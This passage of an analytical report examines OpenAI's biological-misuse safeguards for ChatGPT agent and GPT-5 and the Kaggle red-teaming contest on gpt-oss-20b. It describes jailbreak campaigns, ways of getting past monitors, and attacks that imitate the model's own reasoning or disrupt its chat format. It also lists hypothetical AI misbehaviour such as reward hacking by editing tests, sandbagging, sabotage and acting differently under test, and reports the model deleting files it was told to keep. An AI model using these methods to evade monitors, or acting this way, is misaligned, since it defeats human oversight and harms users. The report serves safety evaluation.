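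The framework also calls for a way to measure each safeguard and a minimum score for it to reach. OpenAI published many of the scores for the two products but hardly any of the minimums, so outsiders can't tell whether most results passed easily or barely.

The system cards contain public summaries of the Safeguards Reports, without the details that could help an attacker. OpenAI states in both cards that the advisory group found the safeguards sufficient.

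### How capable the models were

OpenAI tested the models' biological knowledge using versions it had trained not to refuse. For the ChatGPT agent system card, seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity spent three to five hours each with such a version. They rated it close to a specialist on knowledge questions, but it did worse on tasks that required tools. They thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set back even someone with some experience by months. They worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice.

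SecureBio compared the agent with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. On ten difficult questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. The sample is tiny, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison in the agent's favor. Still, the result fits OpenAI's view that the agent was somewhat better than earlier models.

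SecureBio found GPT-5's reasoning model about as capable as o3. The version with safeguards refused every request in SecureBio's longer tasks, though it rarely refused the short test questions.

Before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI argued that its models were safe because they weren't capable enough to help much with a biological weapon, writing in April 2025 that the models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence. It could no longer rule out that capability in the agent, so its case for release rested on the safeguards.

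The technology news site VentureBeat quotes Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that safeguards had become "an operational requirement". Her colleague Boaz Barak wrote that releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*).

### How well the refusals and monitors worked

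OpenAI measured how often each model gave a safe response without help from the monitors. It used two sets of prompts. One came from people with biosafety-related PhDs who had tried to get forbidden help from the agent. The other resembled real traffic, filtered to leave mostly borderline and high-risk requests.

| Share of safe responses | o4-mini | o3 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
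| Experts' attack prompts | 77.9% | 82.9% | 87.9% | 92.1% |
| Filtered, traffic-like prompts | 90.5% | 89.9% | 96.9% | 95.7% |

The agent gave an unsafe response to about one in eight of the experts' prompts, so OpenAI needed the monitors. GPT-5 did better on the same prompts, but the comparison probably overstates its improvement, because the experts had developed those prompts against the agent and people attacking GPT-5 would have adapted theirs to it.

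OpenAI tested the two monitors separately. It set the first, a fast classifier, to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, and the classifier caught 96%. Anything it misses never reaches the second monitor. The second monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful responses in a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. About a third of the responses it flagged were harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms because it would rather block some legitimate work than miss dangerous answers.

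These figures don't establish how often an unsafe response to a hard prompt would reach the user. Multiplying the agent's 12% rate of unsafe responses by the monitor's 16% miss rate gives about 2%, but OpenAI measured the two rates on different material, and the calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated. The second monitor is itself a language model, so a prompt that misleads the agent may produce a response that also misleads the monitor.

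OpenAI did not repeat the monitor tests for GPT-5, because it was using the same monitors. The framework allows safeguards to carry over from one model to another. However, a monitor's accuracy depends partly on the text it checks, and GPT-5 might phrase its answers differently from the agent.

OpenAI also disclosed that users of the agent might briefly see forbidden information in the running account of its work, even if the monitor then blocked the final answer. OpenAI had not fully fixed this problem, but believed there was only a limited risk that the material would be detailed enough to cause harm.

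### What the human attackers found

Several groups attacked the products before release. They included FAR.AI, which researches AI safety, and Gray Swan, which runs an online platform where people compete to break AI models.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 people with biosafety-related PhDs | ChatGPT agent | Hours not published | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
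| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| 19 people with biology PhDs | GPT-5 through the API | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reported jailbreaks, three with practically useful information |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 through the API | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities and one possible complete bypass with much worse answers |
| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful jailbreak reports |

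VentureBeat mixed up some of the figures on ChatGPT agent's testing. It reported that 16 researchers had 40 hours to test the agent and found seven universal exploits. According to OpenAI's system card, FAR.AI did the 40 hours of testing, and the UK AI Security Institute found the seven universal attacks.

The testers sent in 179 submissions, of which 16 were above the threshold. They considered 110 of the 179 unsafe and thought the other 69 were safe but worth a second look, including 25 where the agent had been too cautious. OpenAI fixed some of the 16 and decided on review that others were allowed content. It did not say how many fell into each group, so the number of real flaws is unknown. VentureBeat also reported 110 attacks with 16 above the threshold, which left out the other 69 submissions, and described the 16 as critical vulnerabilities that OpenAI had resolved.

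For GPT-5, the 19 biology PhDs could share their findings in a group chat, as determined attackers might. They reported a jailbreak about every eight hours, but one that gave practically useful information only about every 127 hours. OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked all three useful jailbreaks.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about the Gray Swan results. It sorted the 277 reports into six types of jailbreak and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI decided that its grading rubrics had wrongly counted the other two as harmful. This is good evidence for the monitor, but the words "would have" suggest that OpenAI checked the responses against it afterwards. If so, the attackers were not trying to get past the monitor when they wrote those prompts, and an attacker who could see it blocking answers might change approach.

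FAR.AI's attackers looked for ways past the whole system and found no jailbreak of GPT-5 that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality answers. They had earlier judged ChatGPT agent more resistant than comparable models they had tested, but warned that its defence depended heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools. If an attacker defeated that monitoring, the rest of the defence might not be enough. OpenAI acted on some of FAR.AI's findings about GPT-5 before release and planned further improvements afterwards.

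### The experiment with novices

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped non-experts. Some participants were experienced red-teamers without a biosafety background, and others were contractors trained in science or engineering but not biology. Each had at least a day to get used to the agent and then took two one-hour quizzes about producing biological agents. For one quiz they could use search engines but no language model, and for the other they could also use ChatGPT agent.

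On one topic, people averaged 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that the agent did not have one.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the study cannot rule out a smaller benefit. A rough calculation from the published figures gives 95% confidence intervals from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 15 for the first topic, and from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 11 for the second.

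OpenAI relied on this experiment when it judged that patient users were unlikely to collect dangerous help piece by piece. It is a weak test of that risk because participants had an hour for each quiz, while OpenAI expects a real attacker to need weeks or months. OpenAI repeats the argument in the GPT-5 system card without describing a new experiment.

### The UK AI Security Institute's attacks

The UK AI Security Institute had much deeper access than the other testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of the institute's work, so the institute's conclusions appear here in OpenAI's words.

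The institute began attacking the biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through both releases. OpenAI gave it non-public prototypes of the safeguards, models with some of the guardrails removed, and the internal policy on biological misuse. The institute could also read the monitors' reasoning to see why they had flagged or passed a response. OpenAI switched off account bans for the testers and built special configurations for them to attack.

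The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. Some of the early testing used o3 with older safeguards. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven before it published the agent card, but wrote that it still had to share the updated system with the institute for further testing. OpenAI therefore seems to have released the agent before the institute could attack the fully patched version.

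By September, OpenAI had handled more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the institute. It fixed some vulnerabilities by changing the product and others by changing how it enforced its policies, and it retrained classifiers to recognise attacks they had missed. The institute also found configuration mistakes in the product that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing a monitor on its own would probably not have revealed these mistakes, because the monitor may work perfectly on everything it receives.

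The institute also found several ways to bypass GPT-5's refusals without making the model less capable. The monitor flagged the resulting content, with one exception. OpenAI writes in the card, published the day it released GPT-5, that one jailbreak "evades all layers of mitigations and is being patched".

OpenAI therefore did not require that a system have no known jailbreaks before release. It argued that an ordinary attacker would have triggered many flags while developing this one and would eventually have lost their account. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the work. Universal attacks on the full system now required sophisticated methods, and developing them triggered many moderation flags.

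This argument relies on OpenAI banning people quickly enough. The institute's work did not test that, because OpenAI had turned the bans off. OpenAI ran a small test during the agent red teaming, in which it sent two days of the testers' traffic through its enforcement system. The system queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned them all. That is encouraging, but OpenAI does not report how long the bans took. It also published no test of its measures against banned users who return under new accounts.

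The flags are also much less of an obstacle to someone who gets a finished jailbreak from somebody else, because that person skips the failed attempts that would have exposed the jailbreak's inventor. OpenAI therefore needs to learn of new jailbreaks quickly, and the bounty can help it do so.

### What the bounties added

In the agent card, OpenAI describes the bounty as a way to "learn and rapidly mitigate" after deployment. It also gives the bounty as one of its reasons for accepting the remaining risk, writing, "we expect to be able to discover and respond to publicly discovered jailbreaks". OpenAI repeats that sentence in the GPT-5 card.

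OpenAI used the existence of a bounty as a reason to release both models, although the bounties had no results. This reason was weaker for GPT-5 because the biology bounty covered only ChatGPT agent on the day GPT-5 was released, and bounty testing of GPT-5 began forty days later. Until then, OpenAI had to rely on social media, its own traffic and any agent jailbreaks that also worked on GPT-5.

Evidence from a bounty might help OpenAI decide whether to release a model, help it improve the safeguards afterwards, or reassure outsiders. Because OpenAI reuses its safeguards, a bounty on GPT-5 could reveal a problem in a later model before OpenAI decides whether to release it.

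A bounty could also lead OpenAI to reconsider a release. In the framework, OpenAI promises to review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. A reproducible universal jailbreak would seem to qualify. OpenAI does not promise to suspend the product during the review, and the GPT-5 release shows that it may tolerate a known jailbreak while it prepares a fix.

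Testing after release can be a good way to improve safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that also tests AI models, had early access to ChatGPT agent and later attacked the released product. It found two software flaws that, combined with a way of hijacking the agent, could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a good example of what a bounty is meant to achieve, although the attack had nothing to do with biology, and OpenAI may need longer to retrain a model or monitor than to fix ordinary software.

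The biology bounties could also have shown how hard it was to find another flaw, because their testers attacked the system after OpenAI had repaired the flaws found before release. Many of the published results from the earlier tests don't show this, since they describe a weaker system than the one the public received.

OpenAI has published far more about its pre-release tests than about its bounties. In the GPT-5 system card, it counts more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers across all its red teaming, which included violent attacks and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads). In September, OpenAI said its biological safeguards had undergone "5000+ hours" of other testing. If this is the same work, the later description overstates how much of it concerned biology. The two GPT-5 biology campaigns with published hours add up to about 460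 hours, though other campaigns had no published total.

### How outsiders judged the releases

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an assessment of the agent release by Teran, one of its technical consultants. She praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence of danger, for its detailed system card and for the extensive outside testing, and recommended the approach as a model for other developers.

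Teran still thought the real test would come in the following months. She asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop people trying to misuse the agent. OpenAI partly answered the question about jailbreaks in September when it described the UK institute's work, though it did not present this as a reply to her. It gave no comparable answer about speed in either system card.

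She also asked how OpenAI would vet people for its trusted access programme, which was to give selected scientists a less restricted version of the agent that would still refuse to help with weapons. In the agent card, OpenAI says it would consider their biosafety and security controls and what they planned to do with the model. These criteria are sensible, but OpenAI had not yet launched the programme, so there was no evidence of how well the vetting worked.

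At least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. The harmful answers it described concerned incendiary or explosive devices, not biology. The security companies NeuralTrust and Tenable each said they had obtained instructions for such devices over a few messages.

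Another company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios. It gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% without safety instructions from a developer and 57.1% with basic ones. These scores come from SPLX's own tests and don't estimate how often GPT-5 behaves safely in normal use.

The claims provide little evidence about the biology safeguards as a whole. OpenAI's first monitor looks for biology-related conversations, so a request about an incendiary device would presumably never reach the second monitor. The claims are better evidence about the model's refusals. In its own test, OpenAI had tried known jailbreaks on GPT-5's reasoning model and got safe responses at least 99.5% of the time in every category. The quicker model gave safe responses 93% to 98% of the time. SC Media does not specify which model the groups attacked.

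A model can score high against known jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Before release, Microsoft's red team found the reasoning model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks, but reported that attacks tailored to the model over several messages occasionally succeeded. NeuralTrust and Tenable both used several messages in their attacks.

An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that the company takes steps to reduce malicious use and is continually improving its safeguards against jailbreaks. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson did not dispute the researchers' claims or say whether OpenAI had fixed the flaws they reported.

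## What counted as a good finding in the Kaggle contest?

A strong entry described a flaw in gpt-oss-20b that nobody had reported before, in enough detail for other people to reproduce it. The judges scored how dangerous the flaw was, how new it was, and how much other researchers could learn from the way the team found it, so a fairly mild flaw could beat a much more serious one.

### What each team submitted

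Teams had three weeks to document up to five findings. The news site Turkmenportal (2025) reported that a team could have at most five members and enter only once.

Each finding needed its own data file in JSON, a text format that software can read easily. According to an event listing for the contest, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, each team also had to provide a write-up explaining its strategy, how it discovered the flaws, which tools it used, what threat the flaws posed and what it learned. Teams could add a notebook (a document that combines code with explanation) so that others could rerun the work.

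This format suited OpenAI's plans for the results. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI promised to publish a report after the contest and release a set of tests based on the validated findings. Other developers could then run those tests on their own models, which is much easier with a structured file than with a screenshot.

Teams had to keep their findings private until the deadline, which stopped them from copying one another. The biology bounties required much stricter secrecy.

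A participant's copy of the rules, also titled *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, allows any method except retraining the model or altering its weights. Teams could write prompts by hand, generate thousands of them automatically, or examine the model's internal activity. The exception makes sense because the contest was a search for flaws in the released model, and a team that retrained gpt-oss-20b to lie would only have shown that it could build a dishonest model. The exception also meant the contest did not test what an attacker could do by retraining.

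### The nine topics

OpenAI listed nine topics of interest. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Topic | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | The model meets the measure of success without doing the task | Asked to fix a program, it edits the program's tests so that they always pass |
| Deception | The model knowingly gives false information to achieve a goal | It claims to have checked a calculation when it hasn't |
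| Hidden motivations | The model pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to give it | It steers users towards one product while claiming to compare them fairly |
| Sabotage | The model deliberately damages the work it is doing | It puts a fault in the code it was asked to write |
| Inappropriate tool use | The model uses a connected tool in a way nobody authorised | Asked to list some files, it deletes them |
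| Data exfiltration | The model sends private information where it should not go | It puts a customer's details into a web search |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately performs worse than it can | It fails a test that it could easily pass |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises a test and may change its behaviour | It follows a safety rule only when it appears to be under test |
| Chain-of-thought issues | The model's written reasoning is misleading or open to manipulation | Its reasoning supports one answer, but it gives another |

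Findings on several of these topics are hard to prove because they involve a claim about why the model behaved as it did. A small language model gets many things wrong, so a false statement might be an ordinary mistake and a low test score might reflect a lack of ability. To demonstrate sandbagging convincingly, a team would need to show that the model could do the task, for example by giving it the same questions with and without a hint that it was taking a test.

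People can look for misbehaviour by reading a reasoning model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its final answer. OpenAI said it had not directly trained the gpt-oss models' chains of thought to look good, since that could make them less useful for this purpose. As a result, the chains of thought can break rules that the final answer follows. In OpenAI's example, the larger model was told never to say "5" in any form. It wrote the number freely in its working and then avoided it in its reply.

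OpenAI also warned developers that the chain of thought might contain false or harmful material and that they should not show it to users. A team that found only such material would therefore have had trouble presenting it as new. A finding that the chain of thought concealed what the model was doing would have been more interesting, because anyone reading it to catch misbehaviour would be misled.

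Biological misuse is not one of the nine topics. OpenAI had tested that risk separately by maliciously fine-tuning the larger model. A biology topic would also have suited the contest poorly, because OpenAI planned to turn the findings into public tests. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the rules mentions a special procedure for a team that found hazardous biological information.

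### How the judges scored a finding

The judges scored each of five qualities from 0 to 10:

- **Severity:** how much harm the flaw could cause.
- **Breadth:** how widely that harm could spread.
- **Novelty:** how far the finding differed from what people already knew.
- **Reproducibility:** how reliably others could get the same result.
- **Methodological insight:** how much others could learn from the way the team had found the flaw.

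The participants' copy of the rules describes what some of the scores mean, including 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. A judge who thought a flaw was worse than a 5 but less serious than a 10 had to choose a score in between. Teams could also earn marks for writing a clear report and for sharing their code and tools.

Suppose one team reports a serious flaw, in which the model sends confidential files to a stranger, but finds it with a well-known kind of attack. Another team finds that the model does slightly worse on certain tests when it recognises them as tests, and develops a new way to measure the effect. If each team submits only one finding and all five qualities count equally, the scores might look like this.

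| Quality | Serious but familiar flaw | Milder but new flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | 8 | 3 |
| Breadth | 5 | 5 |
| Novelty | 1 | 8 |
| Reproducibility | 5 | 8 |
| Methodological insight | 2 | 7 |
| Total out of 50 | 21 | 31 |

The milder flaw scores ten points higher. Giving the serious flaw the maximum severity of 10 would raise its total only to 23. The serious flaw would score higher only if severity counted more than three times as much as each of the other qualities. These totals assume equal weights, since Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the criteria gives none.

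With equal weights, only 20 of the 50 points depend directly on how much harm the flaw could do. The points for novelty and methodological insight reward contributions to research. Reproducibility is relevant to both harm and research, since a flaw that appears reliably is more likely to cause trouble in practice and easier to study.

This is a reasonable way to score a research contest, because OpenAI presumably already knew about the most familiar attacks, and a new way of detecting deception could help people test many other models. But the resulting ranking doesn't necessarily show which of the model's flaws are most dangerous.

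The judges' comments on one entry fit this reading. Nils Durner, who received an honourable mention, quotes them as praising his "particularly interesting work" on sandbagging by a model that recognises when it is being tested. He agrees with the organisers that gpt-oss is suitable for studying this kind of behaviour and developing new ways to measure it.

Durner's results also show why reproducibility deserved its own score. They varied greatly between the companies hosting gpt-oss, and even between runs, so a team that tested one copy of the model once could easily have reported a flaw that other people would never see.

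However, a reproducible result can still be wrong. After the contest, Durner found that a chart in his write-up used the wrong baseline and showed a change in the opposite direction from the real one. Anyone who reran the same comparison would presumably have got the same wrong answer. To catch the error, the judges would have had to examine the experiment's design as well as its output. His entry included other experiments, so the error does not mean that the judges were wrong to commend it.

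### The judges and the prizes

The participant's copy of the rules names seven judges.

| Judge | Affiliation |
| --- | --- |
| Sculley | OpenAI |
| Wolfe | OpenAI |
| Zaremba | OpenAI |
| Bloom | UK AI Security Institute |
| Hobbhahn | Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception |
| Marks | Anthropic |
| Nanda | None given |

OpenAI did not have a majority on this panel, although Sculley also hosted the contest. Durner writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the judges volunteered their time. They had from 27 August to 11 September to score the entries.

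OpenAI divided the $500,000 into ten prizes of $50,000, so a full team of five could win $10,000 per person. The contest did not count towards the points and medals that Kaggle uses to rank its members.

### Why winning meant something different from winning a bounty

In the biology bounties, OpenAI owed a fixed prize only if a tester got all ten answers. A bounty with no winner can therefore be evidence about the safeguards, if enough skilled people tried.

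The Kaggle prizes had no such threshold. OpenAI announced ten awards of $50,000 each, and the judges had to pick the best of whatever arrived. The number of winners therefore doesn't show how safe gpt-oss-20b was. There would still have been ten if the model had been far worse, or if it had been far more robust and the best entries had described milder flaws.

If OpenAI published the severity scores with the descriptions of what they meant, readers could see whether the best entries had found serious problems or minor ones. Without the scores, a top-ten place shows only that an entry beat other entries.

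But the contest had an advantage in attracting people. Someone who suspects a bounty is nearly impossible to win has little reason to spend weeks on it. Kaggle entrants knew that OpenAI planned to pay out the full $500,000, about 14 times the fixed prizes in each bounty, and that they only had to do better than other teams. They could also win with a flaw that appeared only some of the time or affected only certain tasks.

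The contest left more to the judges' opinions than the bounties did. Two sensible people might disagree about whether a flaw deserves a 4 or a 6 for severity, and a difference of a point or two could decide whether an entry won the tenth prize or nothing. Grading the bounties also took judgement, but it didn't require weighing a dangerous answer against original research.

### Jen Weedon's criticism

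Weedon, who has led safety and threat intelligence teams at technology companies, published her criticism two days after the contest opened. She welcomed OpenAI's decision to invite the wider community and thought the contest was real progress. Her main concern was who gets to decide which risks matter and what counts as evidence of them.

Weedon objected in particular to the emphasis on new vulnerabilities. The contest did not emphasise problems that people were already worried about, such as models producing child sexual abuse material or harmful misinformation, and users forming damaging relationships with chatbots. She also pointed out that OpenAI had not made clear which vulnerabilities it considered known, or whether it had dealt with them.

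That uncertainty would have affected the scores. In the example above, the milder flaw got 8 for novelty, but the judges might have given it a 1 if they knew of an earlier report that the team had missed. Losing seven points would have outweighed the five-point difference in severity between the two flaws.

Weedon lists uneven performance across languages among the basic limitations that novelty can overshadow. The example suits gpt-oss, because OpenAI trained the models mostly on English text. A team that found weaker safety behaviour in another language might have identified a problem affecting millions of people but would probably have scored poorly for novelty.

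There is still a good argument for paying for new flaws, because outsiders help a developer most when they find something it did not know to look for, while known problems mainly need to be measured and fixed. Weedon's criticism would be stronger if OpenAI had neglected known problems to look for new ones, but the contest's design doesn't show that it did.

Weedon also distinguishes vulnerabilities from harms. The nine topics describe ways a model can go wrong, without specifying who would get hurt or who would be responsible. This matters for an open-weight model because a business that builds a product on it may be liable for the damage. The criticism applies more to the topics than to the scoring, since the judges had to consider the severity and breadth of the harm. But teams read the topics before deciding what to look for, and the judges could only score what teams submitted.

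Later research supports her view that the organisers' choices shape the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then tested the effect of changing only the instructions. They adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks against each of five open-weight models, 22,500 in total.

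The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they named it with moderate precision. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that because the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, organisers decide which risks it covers when they write them.

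The experiment used an AI attacker and measured how often attacks succeeded, so it doesn't predict how many new flaws people would have found on Kaggle with a different list of topics. But it does give a reason to be cautious when few teams reported a particular harm. The model might rarely cause that harm, or the topics might have led teams to look elsewhere.

Weedon's other main request was that OpenAI explain what happens after the judging: how it weighed different points of view, which risks it chose to fix and why, and whether the findings led to real changes or only to documentation. Otherwise, she wrote, it would be hard to tell real safety work from "accountability theater".

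OpenAI had partly addressed this in its announcement, published before her article, by promising a report and a public set of tests that would let outsiders check the findings. But the announcement did not commit OpenAI to fixing the flaws that teams found, or to explaining which ones it would leave alone.

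## What did the Kaggle contest find, and how were the results published?

The best-documented entries found that gpt-oss-20b usually refused plainly harmful requests, but attackers could often get past its refusals by imitating its reasoning or by attacking it partway through a longer task. One team also found that harmless requests could lead the model to delete files the user wanted to keep. Most of this comes from the teams themselves. OpenAI promised a report and a public set of tests, but neither seems to have been published.

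### How many people took part

The participant's copy of the rules, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions. Later accounts give higher figures. *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a news item from MCML, a machine learning research centre in Munich, gives over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. Holistic AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software, announced on 23 September that it was one of the ten winners, out of more than 600 submissions. Durner also puts the number of submissions above 600.

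The lower figures are probably Kaggle's running totals from shortly before the deadline. An entrant is presumably anyone who signed up, while a submission is a team's complete entry. Between the two counts, entrants rose by about 6% and submissions roughly tripled, which would make sense if many teams that had already signed up submitted in the last few days. The copy of the rules has no date, so this is only an inference.

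MCML dated its news item 27 August, the day after the deadline, but the item includes a top-20 ranking. Judging was due to run until 11 September, so MCML probably wrote or updated the page after 27 August.

Each team could have up to five members and enter only once, so the 600 submissions came from about 600 teams, or between 600 and roughly 3,000 people. Many of the people who signed up therefore never submitted anything.

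### Which entries are public

The organisers announced the winners on Kaggle's discussion board. They awarded ten prizes and also gave honourable mentions, probably ten of them, since Durner congratulates a "Top 20".

Some teams also described their work in papers. Holistic AI entered with University College London, and *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes their winning research in detail. Shuo Chen of MCML and his team received an honourable mention for *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails*. Durner's favourite entry came from Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui, though he doesn't say which award it received. They and a researcher at MIT later tested the same attack on six models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues,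 2025) describes five flaws reported in the team's entry and mentions no award.

| Class of flaw | Entrants | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model treats an attacker's text as its own reasoning | Ye and colleagues | Over 80% success on gpt-oss in the later paper |
| Attackers disrupt the model's reasoning about safety rules | Chen's team | Over 90% success in what appears to be a later paper |
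| The model gives harmful answers inside an agent system | Wicaksono and colleagues | 67% success at one kind of step |
| The model carries out a harmful job in harmless-looking steps | Lin and colleagues | 80% and 70% success in two tests of ten runs |
| The model puts a numerical target ahead of safety | Lin and colleagues | Risky behaviour in about 70% of runs |
| The model handles contradictory rules unpredictably | Lin and colleagues | 44% success, against 20% for rewording alone |
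| The model repeats itself endlessly | Lin and colleagues | 81% of 200 prompts at one setting |
| The model performs differently when it recognises a test | Durner | Results varied widely between hosts and runs |

These entries are a small sample, and only one of them definitely won a prize, so the table is a weak guide to what the ten winners found.

The model's refusals were fairly strong when no attack was used. Lin and colleagues made 30 forbidden requests this way and got no harmful answers. Another entrant's public report, *Deception and emergent harm*, also describes the model as resistant to simple, direct requests but vulnerable to indirect ones. The report lists five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which appears to mean confirmed by the entrant rather than by the judges.

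### Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to think through its safety rules before answering. Several teams attacked this step.

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. Labels mark which parts come from the user, from a tool such as a web browser, or from the model's own reasoning, and the model is supposed to give each source a different amount of authority. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style affects the model more than its label does. If an attacker's text resembles the model's reasoning, the model tends to act on it as if it were the model's own conclusion.

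To test this explanation, they trained a classifier to estimate, from gpt-oss-20b's internal activity, which source the model associates with each piece of text. When they labelled an entire conversation as the user's words, the classifier still gave passages that sounded like reasoning an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning, the same as with the correct labels. Durner describes a similar check in the original contest entry, which makes the finding more convincing because it provides evidence of a cause as well as a success rate.

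The later paper tested the attack on 313 harmful requests. The attack worked more than 80% of the time on both gpt-oss models and on OpenAI's commercial model o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time on three sizes of GPT-5. Without it, requests succeeded at most 4% of the time, even with standard jailbreaks. But the researchers took the figures for standard jailbreaks from OpenAI's model cards, so the comparison may not be exact.

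The GPT-5 result suggests that research on an open-weight model can reveal weaknesses in the same developer's commercial products. It does not show that the attack would have won a biology bounty, because the researchers used general harmful requests and did not set out to test OpenAI's biology monitors.

Chen's team found a related weakness in the model's safety reasoning, which relied on a rigid conversation format and could fail when an attacker disrupted that format. *Strong but Brittle* (2025), which appears to continue this research, reports attack success rates above 90% against gpt-oss on five sets of harmful requests. The methods also worked on open-weight models from other developers, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the problem is not specific to OpenAI's training.

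Lin and colleagues found that reasoning with a familiar structure could get the model to comply even when the content was harmful. Their attack worked 55.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for an earlier attack by other researchers. They reconstructed the earlier attack from a blog post because its authors did not reply before the deadline. Elsewhere in the write-up, they report a rate of 3.3% for what seems to be the same attack, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

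Some of these attacks require control over the conversation's underlying format, which an ordinary user of a chat website doesn't have. Someone who runs gpt-oss at home has that control but could also retrain the model to stop refusing, so these attacks add less danger than their success rates suggest. Ye and Cui's attack is more of a concern for businesses because it works through an ordinary message.

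### Flaws that appear in ordinary use

Lin and colleagues' most practical finding involved no attacker. They asked the model to delete a certain percentage of the ten files in a folder without deleting the three important ones. In two of the three arrangements they tried, the model deleted important files in all ten runs. In the third, which differed only in how they named the files, it did so in one run out of ten.

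The team reports risky behaviour in about 70% of cases, which matches the average of the three arrangements. That figure depends on which arrangements the team chose to test, and a real folder might resemble any of them. With only ten runs, even a result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of around 70%. But the risky behaviour disappeared when the team asked for "most" of the files instead of a percentage, which is good evidence that the percentage in the request mattered.

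This kind of flaw could affect a business that has done nothing unusual. But losing non-critical data scored only 2 out of 10 on the contest's severity scale, so such a finding would have needed high scores on other criteria to win.

The endless repetition is harder to interpret because the researchers' write-up gives its rate at only one setting. When they made the model always choose the most likely next word, the problem affected 162 of 200 prompts. They describe it as especially severe at that setting, which implies that it also occurs at others. Most applications allow some randomness, which makes a model less likely to get stuck in a loop. The researchers suggest that an attacker might use the flaw to waste a company's computing power.

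In their test of contradictory rules, the attack raised the success rate from 3.3% to 44.4%, but rewording the requests alone raised it to 20%. The contradictions therefore added only about 24 percentage points of the 41-point increase.

### The winner's 67% result

Wicaksono and colleagues built an assistant made of six cooperating agents to analyse a shop's sales. They recorded 29 steps of its work, such as calling a tool or handing a task to another agent. At each step they added an attack and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the response. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o-mini gave the response the highest harm rating.

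The researchers first attacked gpt-oss-20b on its own. They used 38 harmful objectives that the model refused when asked directly, and gave an automated attacker four rounds to improve its prompt for each one. The attacker succeeded on 15 objectives, or 39%.

They then took 15 of the 23 objectives that had failed and tried them inside the assistant. This time the attacker had five rounds and could see the work in progress. On average, it succeeded 46% of the time at steps involving a tool and 37% at other steps. The highest rate for any tool was 67% (10 of 15 objectives), for one that handed work to a particular agent.

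Holistic AI's press release describes an exploit that worked 67% of the time in the agent system but "failed entirely when the model was tested in isolation". This makes the difference sound clearer than it was, because the researchers had chosen the exploit's objectives from ones that failed on the model alone, so the standalone success rate was zero by design.

Language models behave partly at random, so the team might have achieved some of the objectives just by trying again. If all 38 were equally difficult, a second attempt on the standalone model would have succeeded about 39% of the time, close to the averages inside the assistant. Some objectives are surely harder than others, which would lower that figure, but the paper reports no second attempt that would settle the question.

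Chance could also explain some of the gap between 67% and the average. If the true success rate were 42% at every step and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 29 steps would reach 10 successes in 15 attempts about three times in four.

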